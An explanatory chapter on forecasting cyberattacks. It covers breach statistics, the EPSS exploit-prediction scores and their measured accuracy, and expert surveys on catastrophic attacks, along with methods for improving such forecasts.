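Edwards and colleagues suggested that attackers may have improved at about the same rate as defenders, which would explain why the number of breaches stayed flat. They called this the Red Queen effect, after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to hold their position against rivals.

If attacks grew while defenses improved, the record of breaches is a poor guide to what would happen if defenders stopped improving. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year on a group of firms and 2% succeed, causing 20 breaches. Some years later they make 4,000 attempts, but better security has cut the success rate to 0.5%, so there are still 20 breaches. A manager who sees only the breaches may think the threat hasn't changed and therefore cut the security budget. If the success rate then went back to 2%, there would be 80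 breaches a year, an increase the manager could not have predicted from the record.

Counting attempts as well as breaches would help in this case, but not when a defence deters attackers from trying. The control in the earlier worked example cut the probability of an attack from 62.5% to 18.75%. An analyst who arrived later and saw few attacks might conclude that nobody wanted to attack the firm and recommend removing the control, which would raise the probability back to 62.5%.

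The record can also make a useful defence look harmful. Woods and Böhme found that, in simple comparisons, firms that spend more on security or even install software updates can appear to suffer more break-ins. One reason is that large, well-known firms attract more attacks and also spend more. If such a firm faces 1,000 attempts and stops 99% of them, it has ten incidents, while a small firm that faces 100 attempts and stops 97% has three. Woods and Böhme report that once studies account for threat and exposure, the level of security is important in explaining who suffers a break-in.

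Many firms invest in security after an attack, so the order of events also matters. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* addresses this with a survey of Israeli firms and an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects whether a firm adopts precautions but is otherwise unrelated to whether it suffers an incident. The researchers took theirs from questions about a cybersecurity directive. With this correction, and after accounting for how attractive each firm was as a target, they found that adopting more controls reduced the chance of a breach. Part of that reduction could come from attackers moving to firms without the controls.

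## Predicting which software flaws will be exploited

Forecasters have far more evidence about the exploitation of software flaws than about data breaches, because attackers try to exploit about 12,000 different flaws every month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses that evidence to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit each publicly listed flaw within the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, has published the scores for free since 2021.

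Companies want such forecasts because they can't repair everything at once. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which describes the third version of EPSS, cites research in which the median company repaired 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Many companies choose which flaws to repair by severity, using a 0-to-10 scale called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It rates how much harm a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit, but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to try.

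### What the score predicts

EPSS forecasts "exploitation activity", which means any recorded attempt to use a flaw, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The records come from honeypots (decoy machines) and systems that monitor network traffic for known attack patterns. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published. A score of 0.2 means a 20% chance that at least one sensor anywhere will record an attempt in the next 30 days.

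The third version used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including the vendor, the flaw's age, the type of programming error, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. The variables about published exploit code had the most influence on the model's predictions. The model combines the variables through a series of decision trees, each trained to correct errors left by the earlier ones. The developers trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, used it to score every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with exploitation activity over the next 30 days.

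FIRST publishes new scores daily. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) follows one flaw whose score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 after 30 days. About seven weeks later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The model changes much less often than the scores. Every archived score in the study, which runs from March 2025 into spring 2026, came from the same version. Daily changes in the scores reflect new information about the flaws, while the relationships the model learned stay fixed until the next version.

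### Choosing a threshold

Precision is the share of the repaired flaws that attackers go on to exploit. Recall is the share of all exploited flaws that the company repaired. Suppose a firm has 1,000 open flaws that resemble published flaws in general, and attackers will exploit 40 of them somewhere in the coming month. At the rates that Jacobs and colleagues measured, the firm could expect roughly these results:

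| What the firm repairs | Repairs | Exploited flaws among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0.36 or more | 35 | 27 | 77% | 68% |
| Scores of 0.088 or more | 73 | 33 | 45% | 82% |
| The highest-scoring 15% | 150 | 36 | 24% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.36 to 0.088 requires 38 more repairs and catches six more exploited flaws. Extending repairs to the top 15% requires another 77 and catches three more.

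A firm that trusts the scores as probabilities can also derive a threshold from its costs. Suppose that repairing a flaw now, instead of in next month's scheduled update, costs an extra $500. If attackers exploit the flaw somewhere this month, the firm estimates a 1% chance that they will break into its network and cause a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is then $5,000 times the score, so an early repair pays for itself at scores above 0.1. If the chance of a break-in were 0.2%, the threshold would be 0.5. EPSS doesn't provide the chance of a break-in, which depends on the firm's own defences and on how widely attackers use the flaw.

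### Measured performance

The fifth and newest version of EPSS went live on 15 June 2026. According to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by the model's developer, Empirical Security, it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The measure appears to be the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Jacobs and colleagues used that measure in 2022 and reported only 0.051 for severity scores.

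Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* directly compares the fourth version of EPSS with severity scores. A firm that repaired every flaw with a severity of 7 or more would have repaired 50.7% of flaws and caught 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days, with a precision of about 6%. Using EPSS, it could have caught about the same share by repairing 6% of flaws, with a precision of 47%.

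These are the developers' own results, and outsiders can't fully reproduce them because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model. Martinuz and Ceravolo independently tested the fourth version of EPSS. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, none of which CISA had listed within 30 days of publication, and selected the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by severity as of day 30. CISA listed 40 of the 38,368 flaws in the following 180 days. The EPSS selection included 16 of these and the severity selection included 5, while a random 5% would have included about two. Many flaws tied at a severity of 9.8, but the severity selection would have included at most 9 however the ties were broken.

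For flaws published in the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and ranking by severity caught 4, though the severity result could have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken. Eleven cases are too few to show that EPSS had lost its lead. The test was also harder than the task its developers had set, because it left out flaws that CISA had listed quickly and counted later listings instead of sensor records. Even so, a firm that followed EPSS in 2025 would have missed 24 of the 40.

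There is less evidence on calibration. Jacobs and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0162 for the third version and called it very low, but it is low largely because exploitation is rare. Sensors recorded attempts on about 4% of flaws in the test month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS reduced that error by about 60%, a real but less dramatic improvement. The developers' plot of predicted against observed frequencies is better evidence, and it lies close to the line for perfect calibration. Independent researchers have tested how well EPSS ranks flaws, but apparently not whether attackers try to exploit 20% of the flaws scored at 0.2.

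### Why adaptation matters less here

Attackers who don't care whom they hit have good reason to reuse whatever works. In *Security Events and Vulnerability Data for Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, Allodi and Massacci cite a study in which the average exploit kit, a package of ready-made attacks, used 11 exploits. They also cite evidence that, for some types of software, 5% of the flaws account for 95% of attacks. The sensor records behind EPSS show similar repetition. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 different flaws in December 2022 alone, about two-thirds as many as the sensors had recorded in six and a half years.

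Because the developers see thousands of outcomes a month, they can also quickly tell when attackers' habits have changed and train a new version. The third version's accuracy declined only slightly in two years. The bioterrorism analysts had no comparable way to discover that their probabilities were out of date.

The scores are public, however, so attackers could choose low-scoring flaws that defenders have left unrepaired, much as the attacker in Brown and Cox's example avoids the top of the defender's list. Jacobs and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2023 but knew of no evidence that it was happening. This tactic would probably not work for long in a mass campaign, because the resulting exploit code and online discussion would raise the score. An attacker who needs only one victim could use it without changing the score.

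### What the sensors miss

EPSS can't score a flaw that nobody has disclosed. Attackers who find one first can exploit it before the vendor knows about it (a zero-day attack). According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 22.4% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known, and fewer than 20% scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them. Those low scores could still be accurate, because if 1,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of being exploited, attackers will exploit about 20 of them.

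Other warnings leave defenders little time to act, because the flaws are listed as exploited soon after they are published. Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts imply that CISA listed 132 of the 2025 flaws within 210 days of publication, 70 of them within a week. For early 2026, 27 of the 44 listed flaws were in the catalogue within a week.

The sensors also record only attacks that someone has programmed them to recognise. Most sit where company networks meet the internet, so they are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, cars or industrial controls. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that the wait for detection rules delays the evidence and biases the scores towards flaws that attackers commonly exploit. In effect, the model partly predicts which flaws security companies will write detection rules for. If a spy agency uses a flaw once, against one ministry,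 the sensors will probably record nothing. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a specific target won't use the flaw.

### Combining the scores of several flaws

A company usually wants to know about a whole server or network. If attackers' use of each flaw is independent of the others, the probability that they exploit at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

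For a server with five flaws scored at 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, this gives about a 42% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99) that someone somewhere in the world will try to exploit at least one of them. The chance of a break-in on this server may be far smaller.

The independence assumption fails when attackers add several flaws to a tool at the same time, or need two for a single attack. The probability would be 30% if attackers used the other four flaws only in months when they also used the first, and 48%, the sum of the scores, if they never used two in the same month. Dependence matters little here because one flaw accounts for most of the total score. For 200 flaws scored at 0.01 each, the formula gives 87%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

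Combining many low scores also magnifies errors in calibration. The tracking site cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day the fifth version of EPSS took over. Its *CVE-2026-5213* shows another rising from 0.04% to 0.71%. For a company with 500 flaws like the first, the estimated chance of at least one exploitation would have risen from 36% to 97% overnight, although attackers had presumably done nothing new. Two flaws can't show how common such jumps were, but a company that combines many low scores should check the effect of each new version before acting on the total.

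### NIST's measure of past exploitation

In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Mell and Spring (2025) propose using a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. They apply the same formula to a single flaw over time, taking its score at the start of each 30-day period since the flaw was published, multiplying together the probabilities that it was not exploited in each period, and subtracting the result from 1. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16, but its estimated probability of past exploitation over 20 periods was 0.70.

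Mell and Spring wanted the measure partly because EPSS underestimates the danger from flaws that attackers have already used. EPSS's developers had tried adding recent sensor records as an input, but the model then gave very low scores to every flaw without a record. They advise users to rely on evidence of exploitation where it exists. Mell and Spring say the model does not account for past exploitation, which is a slight overstatement because its third version used CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws as an input.

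They also describe their result as a lower bound, but it is more likely to be too high. Suppose 100 flaws each score 0.1 every month for a year, and attackers exploit the same ten every month and no others. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the flaws are exploited each month. Yet the formula gives every flaw a 72% chance of past exploitation, which implies 72 exploited flaws instead of ten. The formula should use the monthly chance for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, but the score averages such flaws with the ones attackers keep exploiting.

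The December 2022 figures suggest that attackers return to the same flaws. The measure implied that they had exploited 39,925 published flaws by January 2025, more than three times the number the EPSS sensors had recorded by the end of 2022. The two extra years and the less accurate early scores could explain some of that gap. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the margin of error is unknown and ask companies for data to test the measure.

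The measure may still help maintainers of catalogues of exploited flaws decide what to investigate. CISA's catalogue had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all published flaws. It includes only flaws that have a remedy and affect systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure. Federal agencies must repair these flaws by a deadline, usually within two weeks. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list of 4,599 flaws. Neither NIST's measure nor EPSS can replace these lists. Even when Mell and Spring selected every flaw with a probability above 0.1, they found no more than 60% of CISA's entries.

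### One company's own alarms

To get from exploitation somewhere to exploitation at one organisation, an analyst needs data from that organisation. Allodi and Massacci used a month of security alarms and scans of 376 systems at a large financial company, from March 2016. They considered only untargeted attacks by automated tools, and estimated the risk to a type of system from three quantities:

- the probability that someone attacks the company at all;
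- the share of the company's alarms that concern this type of system;
- the probability that the attacker has an exploit for at least one of its flaws.

For the third, they assumed that the attacker can exploit k flaws, drawn at random from all those in the company's network. If the network has 1,000 flaws, ten of them on the system in question, an attacker who can exploit ten flaws has a 9.6% chance of being able to exploit at least one on that system.

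The results reversed some of the company's own ratings. Its assessors had rated the services that let one computer run procedures on another as low risk, but these ranked highest in the model, with about one automated attack in 20,000 expected to succeed. The assessors had given their highest ratings to login, email and file-sharing services, which ranked near the bottom in the model. Allodi and Massacci say this doesn't prove their estimates are better, because they had no record of actual break-ins to compare with either ranking.

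They also couldn't settle the first quantity, because it is close to zero when measured as the share of incoming traffic that is malicious and close to one when measured as the share of days with at least one attack. The ranking doesn't depend on it, but an insurer or a budget planner would need it. The assumption of a random draw is harder to defend, since their own sources show that attackers concentrate on a few flaws. An analyst could improve on it by giving more weight to flaws with high EPSS scores.

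### More flaws and less time in 2026

AI systems have become good at finding flaws, and the number of disclosures has grown much faster than forecasters expected. FIRST had predicted 66,000 for 2026, but the count passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count was above 100,000 by 18 November. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in Greig's (2026) news article *Google*.

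Exploitation has increased too. Google counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. (Google's count is far below the 12,000 a month in the EPSS data, which include old flaws and failed attempts.) Google attributed the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that vendors had already disclosed, rather than to a surge in zero-days. An AI agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. The security company Zafran cites figures from Google's subsidiary Mandiant in which the typical time to exploitation fell from 63 days to below zero in seven years, meaning that exploitation now typically comes first.

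So far AI seems to have helped people find flaws more than exploit them. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used only 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. But Google had already described the first publicly documented zero-day exploit built with AI in May. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, criminals used a language model to find a way around two-factor login. EPSS could not have warned anyone about the flaw, because it was not yet public.

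EPSS has kept up with the number of disclosed flaws. Every eligible flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's study had an EPSS score 30 days after publication, whereas 18% of those from 2025 and 8% of those from early 2026 had no usable severity score. It is less clear whether EPSS's probabilities are still accurate. If disclosures double while attackers exploit the same number of flaws, the average flaw's chance of being exploited halves, and a model trained on earlier data will overestimate it. The model will underestimate that chance if AI makes exploits easier to write.

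The kind of flaw is also changing. Kovacs (2026), in another article titled *Google*, reports that AI-discovered flaws more often let an attacker run code remotely, which was among the strongest influences on scores in the third version. The fifth version outperformed the fourth on data from May 2026, so the older model had room to improve, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from fresher data. Researchers can't use Martinuz and Ceravolo's test to find out until 2027, when enough 180-day periods will have ended for flaws that the fifth version scored.

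Even with better probabilities, companies could still repair flaws too late. The EPSS developers chose a 30-day forecast to match the monthly cycle on which many companies repair flaws. A company on that cycle could have had a perfect forecast for the BeyondTrust flaw and still repaired it weeks after the first attacks.

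## Expert forecasts of catastrophic attacks and ways to improve them

The developers of EPSS can compare their forecasts with thousands of exploited flaws every month, but someone who forecasts a catastrophic attack may wait ten years for one outcome. Most experts who warn of such attacks give neither a date nor a probability. Surveys published in 2005, 2014 and 2023 did set deadlines, which have all passed. The 2005 survey covered nuclear and other mass-casualty weapons and asked for percentages. The later two covered cyberattacks and asked only for a yes-or-no answer or a verbal rating, so their forecasts are much harder to score.

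### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in weapons and national security. He chose people whose opinions he respected and did not present the result as a scientific poll. Eighty-five replied, including a former director of the CIA and two former defence secretaries. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published the questions and a summary of the answers:

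| Attack | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years | Outcome by mid-2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world | 10% | 20% | 29.2% | None |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 20% | 32.6% | None |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 15% | 30.5% | Disputable |
| Dirty bomb affecting "a major portion of a city" | 25% | 40% | 39.8% | None |

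The chemical question shows that ambiguous wording can make even a numerical forecast impossible to score. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq added chlorine tanks to truck bombs and killed dozens of people, though the blast caused most of the deaths. In 2013 sarin killed hundreds in Ghouta, near Damascus, but most Western governments blamed the Syrian army, which is not a terrorist group in the usual sense. Someone scoring the forecast would count neither attack under a strict reading of the question but might count both under a loose one.

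### What a quiet decade refutes

A decade without an attack can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast gave an attack a probability of 100%. Four of the 79 people who estimated the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years did so, and they were wrong. The median forecast of 20% implied an 80% chance of no attack, and a sceptic's forecast of 1% would have implied a 99% chance. Someone who trusted those two forecasts equally in 2005 should have favoured the sceptic's by 2015, but only by about 55 to 45.

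Higher estimates are easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told members of the US Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or perhaps 10%. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and estimated the true figure at about a tenth of Garwin's. More than nineteen years have since passed without such an attack. The chance of nineteen years without one is 1.4% at a constant 20% a year, and 68% at 2%. This is evidence against a continuing 20% annual risk, but not necessarily against Garwin's estimate, which covered only the following year.

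Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of all four kinds of attack was as much as 70% over ten years. He warned that nobody could calculate it by multiplying probabilities, because the risks aren't independent. Someone who held all four ten-year medians could put the combined risk as low as 40%, if the other attacks happened only in decades with a dirty bomb, or as high as 95%, if no two kinds happened in the same decade. A decade with no attack of any kind is therefore some evidence against the group's forecasts, but how much depends on how the risks are related, which Lugar didn't ask about.

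There is better evidence that the respondents were too pessimistic about how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Of the 77 who gave a ten-year forecast, 69 expected at least two more, as did 60 of the 63 who gave a twenty-year forecast. North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, is the only country that might count in either period. One respondent had already reread the survey with some irony in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (December 2009).

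Even here, the forecasts may have failed partly because governments acted to reduce the danger. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and the United States spent heavily to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union through a programme Lugar co-founded.

Other experts disagreed far more than Lugar's respondents did. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras reviewed several analysts' estimates for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and found that they differ widely. Robert Downes and Christopher Hobbs found that estimates of nuclear terrorism differ by up to a factor of a billion. Differences in wording can't explain most of that, since changing the period from one year to ten, for example, multiplies a small probability by only about ten. If a decision maker relies on one expert, the choice of expert therefore largely determines the estimate.

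### Pew's question about 2025

In 2014 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked whether a major cyberattack would, by 2025, do "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect itself and its people. Pew's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* defines widespread harm as significant loss of life, or losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". The survey had 1,642 respondents. According to Next TV's news report *Pew*, 61% answered yes and 39% no.

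Pew had invited anyone on certain mailing lists to take part, including lists for internet researchers, political scientists and sociologists, according to Pew Research Center's *About this report and survey* (2014). SecurityWeek's *‘Major’ Hacking Attack in US Looms* described the respondents as cybersecurity experts and placed the predicted attack in the United States, though Pew had asked about any nation.

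The written comments show that people meant different things by yes. Herbert Lin, whose classification of attackers the IRGC workshop used, appears among the yes answers, but he thought sabotage of individual enterprises was more likely and that large-scale damage might come from cyberattacks combined with physical ones. Another yes respondent wrote that he "would not say" such an attack would have caused widespread harm, only that the risks would be there. Jason Pontin, then editor of *MIT Technology Review*, cited the Stuxnet worm as an attack that had already happened, but conceded that it fell below Pew's threshold.

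It is also unclear whether the kind of attack Pew asked about has happened. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage by the usual estimate, spread over many countries, so it seems to fall short of tens of billions in one nation. But Pew's definition included theft, and the Microsoft engineer Christian Huitema thought in 2014 that thefts of trade secrets were already worth that much. If many thefts together count as an attack, then by his estimate one had already happened when Pew asked.

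Even if the outcome were clear, the 61% could not be scored fairly as a forecast, because it is the share of people who answered yes, not a probability. Someone who thinks an attack is 51% likely would answer yes, and so would someone who is certain of one. If everyone answered yes above 50% and no below it, the group's average probability could have been anywhere from about 31% (0.61 × 50%) to about 81% (0.61 × 100% + 0.39 × 50%).

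### A catastrophic event within two years

For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023* (2023), the World Economic Forum asked security and business leaders how likely it was that geopolitical instability would lead to a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event in the next two years". Among security leaders, 46% chose "very likely", 47% "moderately likely" and 7% "not very likely". Among business leaders, the figures were 45%, 41% and 14%. The whole survey had 117 responses.

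The World Economic Forum's press release, *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023), stated the forecast more firmly than the report did. It changed "moderately or very likely" to "likely", and its headline changed "event" to "cyberattack". The release attributes the findings to surveys, workshops and interviews with more than 300 experts, although the report's appendix puts the number of leaders consulted at 151.

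People can choose the same verbal rating while having very different probabilities in mind. The security leaders' average forecast was about 47% if the three answers meant 5%, 30% and 70%, but about 23% if they meant 1%, 10% and 40%. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent found in the 1950s that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

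The Forum doesn't appear to have defined "catastrophic" either. In February 2024 a criminal gang that wanted money, rather than a political result, attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, and disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the United States. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. The CrowdStrike failure was a far-reaching cyber event, but it was not an attack and geopolitical instability did not cause it. Leaders who answered "very likely" could cite either event as confirmation, while those who answered "not very likely" could reject both.

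### Questions that someone can settle

The easiest remedy is to word the question so that people who disagree about the risk can later agree on whether the event happened. The Forum could have asked, "Between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024, will a single cyberattack cause at least $10 billion in damage, according to a named insurer's published estimate?" The threshold is arbitrary, and the insurer may be wrong, but everyone would know which forecasts had failed.

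A forecasting question that specifies the method of attack can miss attackers who switch methods. *Simple Risk Analysis*, a guide by the security specialist Ryan McGeehan, compares several ways to describe a bank robbery. A question about a robber who climbs in through the ductwork covers only that method, so if the bank blocks the ducts, its estimate will fall even if robbers switch to bribing a guard. A question about any attack on the vault that costs the bank more than $10,000 covers both methods. Forecasters of cyberattacks should likewise define the event by the harm, unless they want to test one particular defence.

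### Base rates and decomposition

With a clear question, a forecaster can start from a base rate and adjust it for how the present case differs. Suppose five cyberattacks in ten years have each closed a hospital in some country for more than two weeks. At a constant rate of one every two years, the chance of at least one next year is 39%. If three of the five came in the last three years, a forecaster who uses only those years gets 63%. These two figures are a more useful starting point for discussion than an impression of how threatening the news has been.

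Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament and found that those who cited comparable past cases in their explanations tended to be more accurate. This correlation is encouraging, though it may arise because better forecasters are more inclined to cite such cases.

Decomposition, in which forecasters estimate the steps of an attack separately, has a more mixed record. Gomez and colleagues found only modest gains in their experiment on an election, a cannabis drink and a tennis player, and these may have come from pulling forecasts towards 50%. Decomposition can also make forecasts worse. When people list the ways something could happen, each becomes easier to imagine, and the separate probabilities often add up to more than they gave the event as a whole. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, found this in political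 experts who worked through scenarios, some of whom gave the alternatives probabilities that totalled well over 100%. A panel that decomposes an attack should therefore also estimate the whole directly and explain any large difference.

### Training and tournaments

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend calibration training in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). Trainees give 90% ranges for facts they don't know, such as the year of an invention, then see the answers and try again. They also imagine choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the answer lies within their range, and the other gives them a 90% chance of winning $1,000 by spinning a wheel. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

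Most people improve within hours, but a short test can overstate their calibration. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten, compared with 74% for a properly calibrated person. A trainer needs several dozen questions to tell them apart with any confidence. The exercise also uses facts that somebody already knows. McGeehan writes that practice on any subject is useful. That is plausible for learning to widen one's ranges, but a person can judge accurately how little they know about inventions and still misjudge a foreign intelligence service.

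Forecasting tournaments test people on real future events. Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over two decades, and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules were more accurate than the experts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a competition to find out how to improve forecasts. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training in probability. According to Chang and colleagues, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the correlation with base rates.

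Each year the researchers also put the best 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters", who generally stayed ahead in later years. If they had only been lucky, most would have fallen back to the average. R Street Institute (2021), a US think tank, notes evidence that polls of trained and talented forecasters can beat prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes, in some respects, although other studies favour the markets.

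McGeehan's guide repeats a popular claim that such amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in 2022 that this comparison was unfair, because the organisers combined the amateurs' forecasts using a sophisticated formula, while the analysts traded on an internal market. This difference in method may explain much of the gap.

### Combining several experts

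RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, a facilitator shows everyone the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or to change one's mind. In a review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

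The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds open discussion. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. The group then discusses the differences, mainly to find misunderstandings and share evidence, and does not have to agree. Each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator averages the second estimates. Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the protocol during the IARPA tournament, where second estimates were generally better than first ones.

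Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, experts give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke calculates how probable the expert's actual pattern would be if the expert were well calibrated, then multiplies that by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. The product sets the expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration get a weight of zero. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) found that these weights outperformed equal weights in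 most of 33 professional studies, even on test questions not used to set the weights.

McGeehan's guide contains an example with three forecasters who estimate how often something will happen. They give 75%, 80% and 40% to "never", so their probabilities for at least one occurrence are 25%, 20% and 60%. The table combines these in five ways, then does the same for an invented catastrophe to which three experts give 1%, 5% and 30%:

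| Rule | McGeehan's example (25%, 20%, 60%) | Rare catastrophe (1%, 5%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 35% | 12% |
| Median | 25% | 5% |
| Average of the logarithms of the odds | 33% | 5.8% |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 27% | 5.1% |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 44.5% | 19.6% |

In McGeehan's example, the highest result is less than twice the lowest. For the catastrophe, the highest is almost four times the lowest, because the experts' estimates differ thirtyfold and the largest estimate dominates a simple average. The weights given to the experts affect the result most, and they would have to come from test questions about something else, such as the number of ransomware attacks reported last year.

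Discussion can remove some of the disagreement before the estimates are combined. For example, the expert who estimated 30% may have counted long power cuts as catastrophes while the others counted only deaths. If she lowers her estimate to 6% on learning this, the simple average falls from 12% to 4%. But a facilitator who presses for agreement may hide a real difference of opinion, so it helps to report the individual estimates as well.

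Researchers also found in the tournaments that they could improve the scores of a combined forecast by pushing it further from 50%, because forecasters who each hold different evidence are too cautious on average. This technique needs care with rare events. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%, but it also turns the 12% chance of a catastrophe into 1.8%. The lower figure would be right if the experts had independent reasons for doubt, but it could dangerously understate the risk if they were all just unsure.

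### Tests on hostile acts

Few researchers have tried these methods on attacks. IARPA's CAUSE programme, which began in the mid-2010s, tested whether computers could forecast cyberattacks from signals outside the victim's network, such as posts on hacker forums. Palash Goyal and colleagues (2018) reported that such signals improved their predictions of attacks on real organisations. These forecasts covered common events, such as malicious emails and malware, which produce enough cases to train a model. CAUSE, like EPSS, is therefore evidence that frequent attacks are partly predictable, but it provides no direct evidence about catastrophic ones.

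McGeehan has run panels of security professionals and published their scores. *Previous Forecasts* describes a case in which nine panellists estimated how many warnings about malicious packages NPM, a widely used library of JavaScript code, would issue in December 2018. Their combined 90% range was 0 to 2.8. NPM issued none, and the panel scored 0.01, which is (1 − 0.9)². A panel that was always 90% confident and right 90% of the time would average 0.09, so one good score is weak evidence of accuracy. The panel also had several years of NPM's records to consult.

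In 2022 the organisers of the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament tried forecasting with a larger crowd. Writing in Lawfare, they called the tournament a beta experiment and said they hoped to learn whether such predictions could offer lessons about the security of companies and systems. According to Metaculus' *White Hat Cyber*, the forecasting site planned about 30 questions, with forecasts closing at the end of 2022 and a prize pool of $2,500.

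Thirty questions are enough to reveal severe overconfidence but too few to check small probabilities. If forecasters gave 10% to each of 30 independent events, they would expect three to happen, and six would not be very surprising. If the true chance of each were 20%, there would still be a 61% chance that six or fewer happened. If it were 1%, most likely none of the 30 would happen.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a more serious but imperfect test. Many specialists expected devastating cyberattacks on Ukraine, and some expected attacks on the countries that supported it. On the day of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which also cut remote access to wind turbines in Germany. In April, Ukraine reported that it had stopped an attack on its electricity grid. President Biden warned American companies in March that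 Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks on them, but no destructive attack on American infrastructure became public that year.

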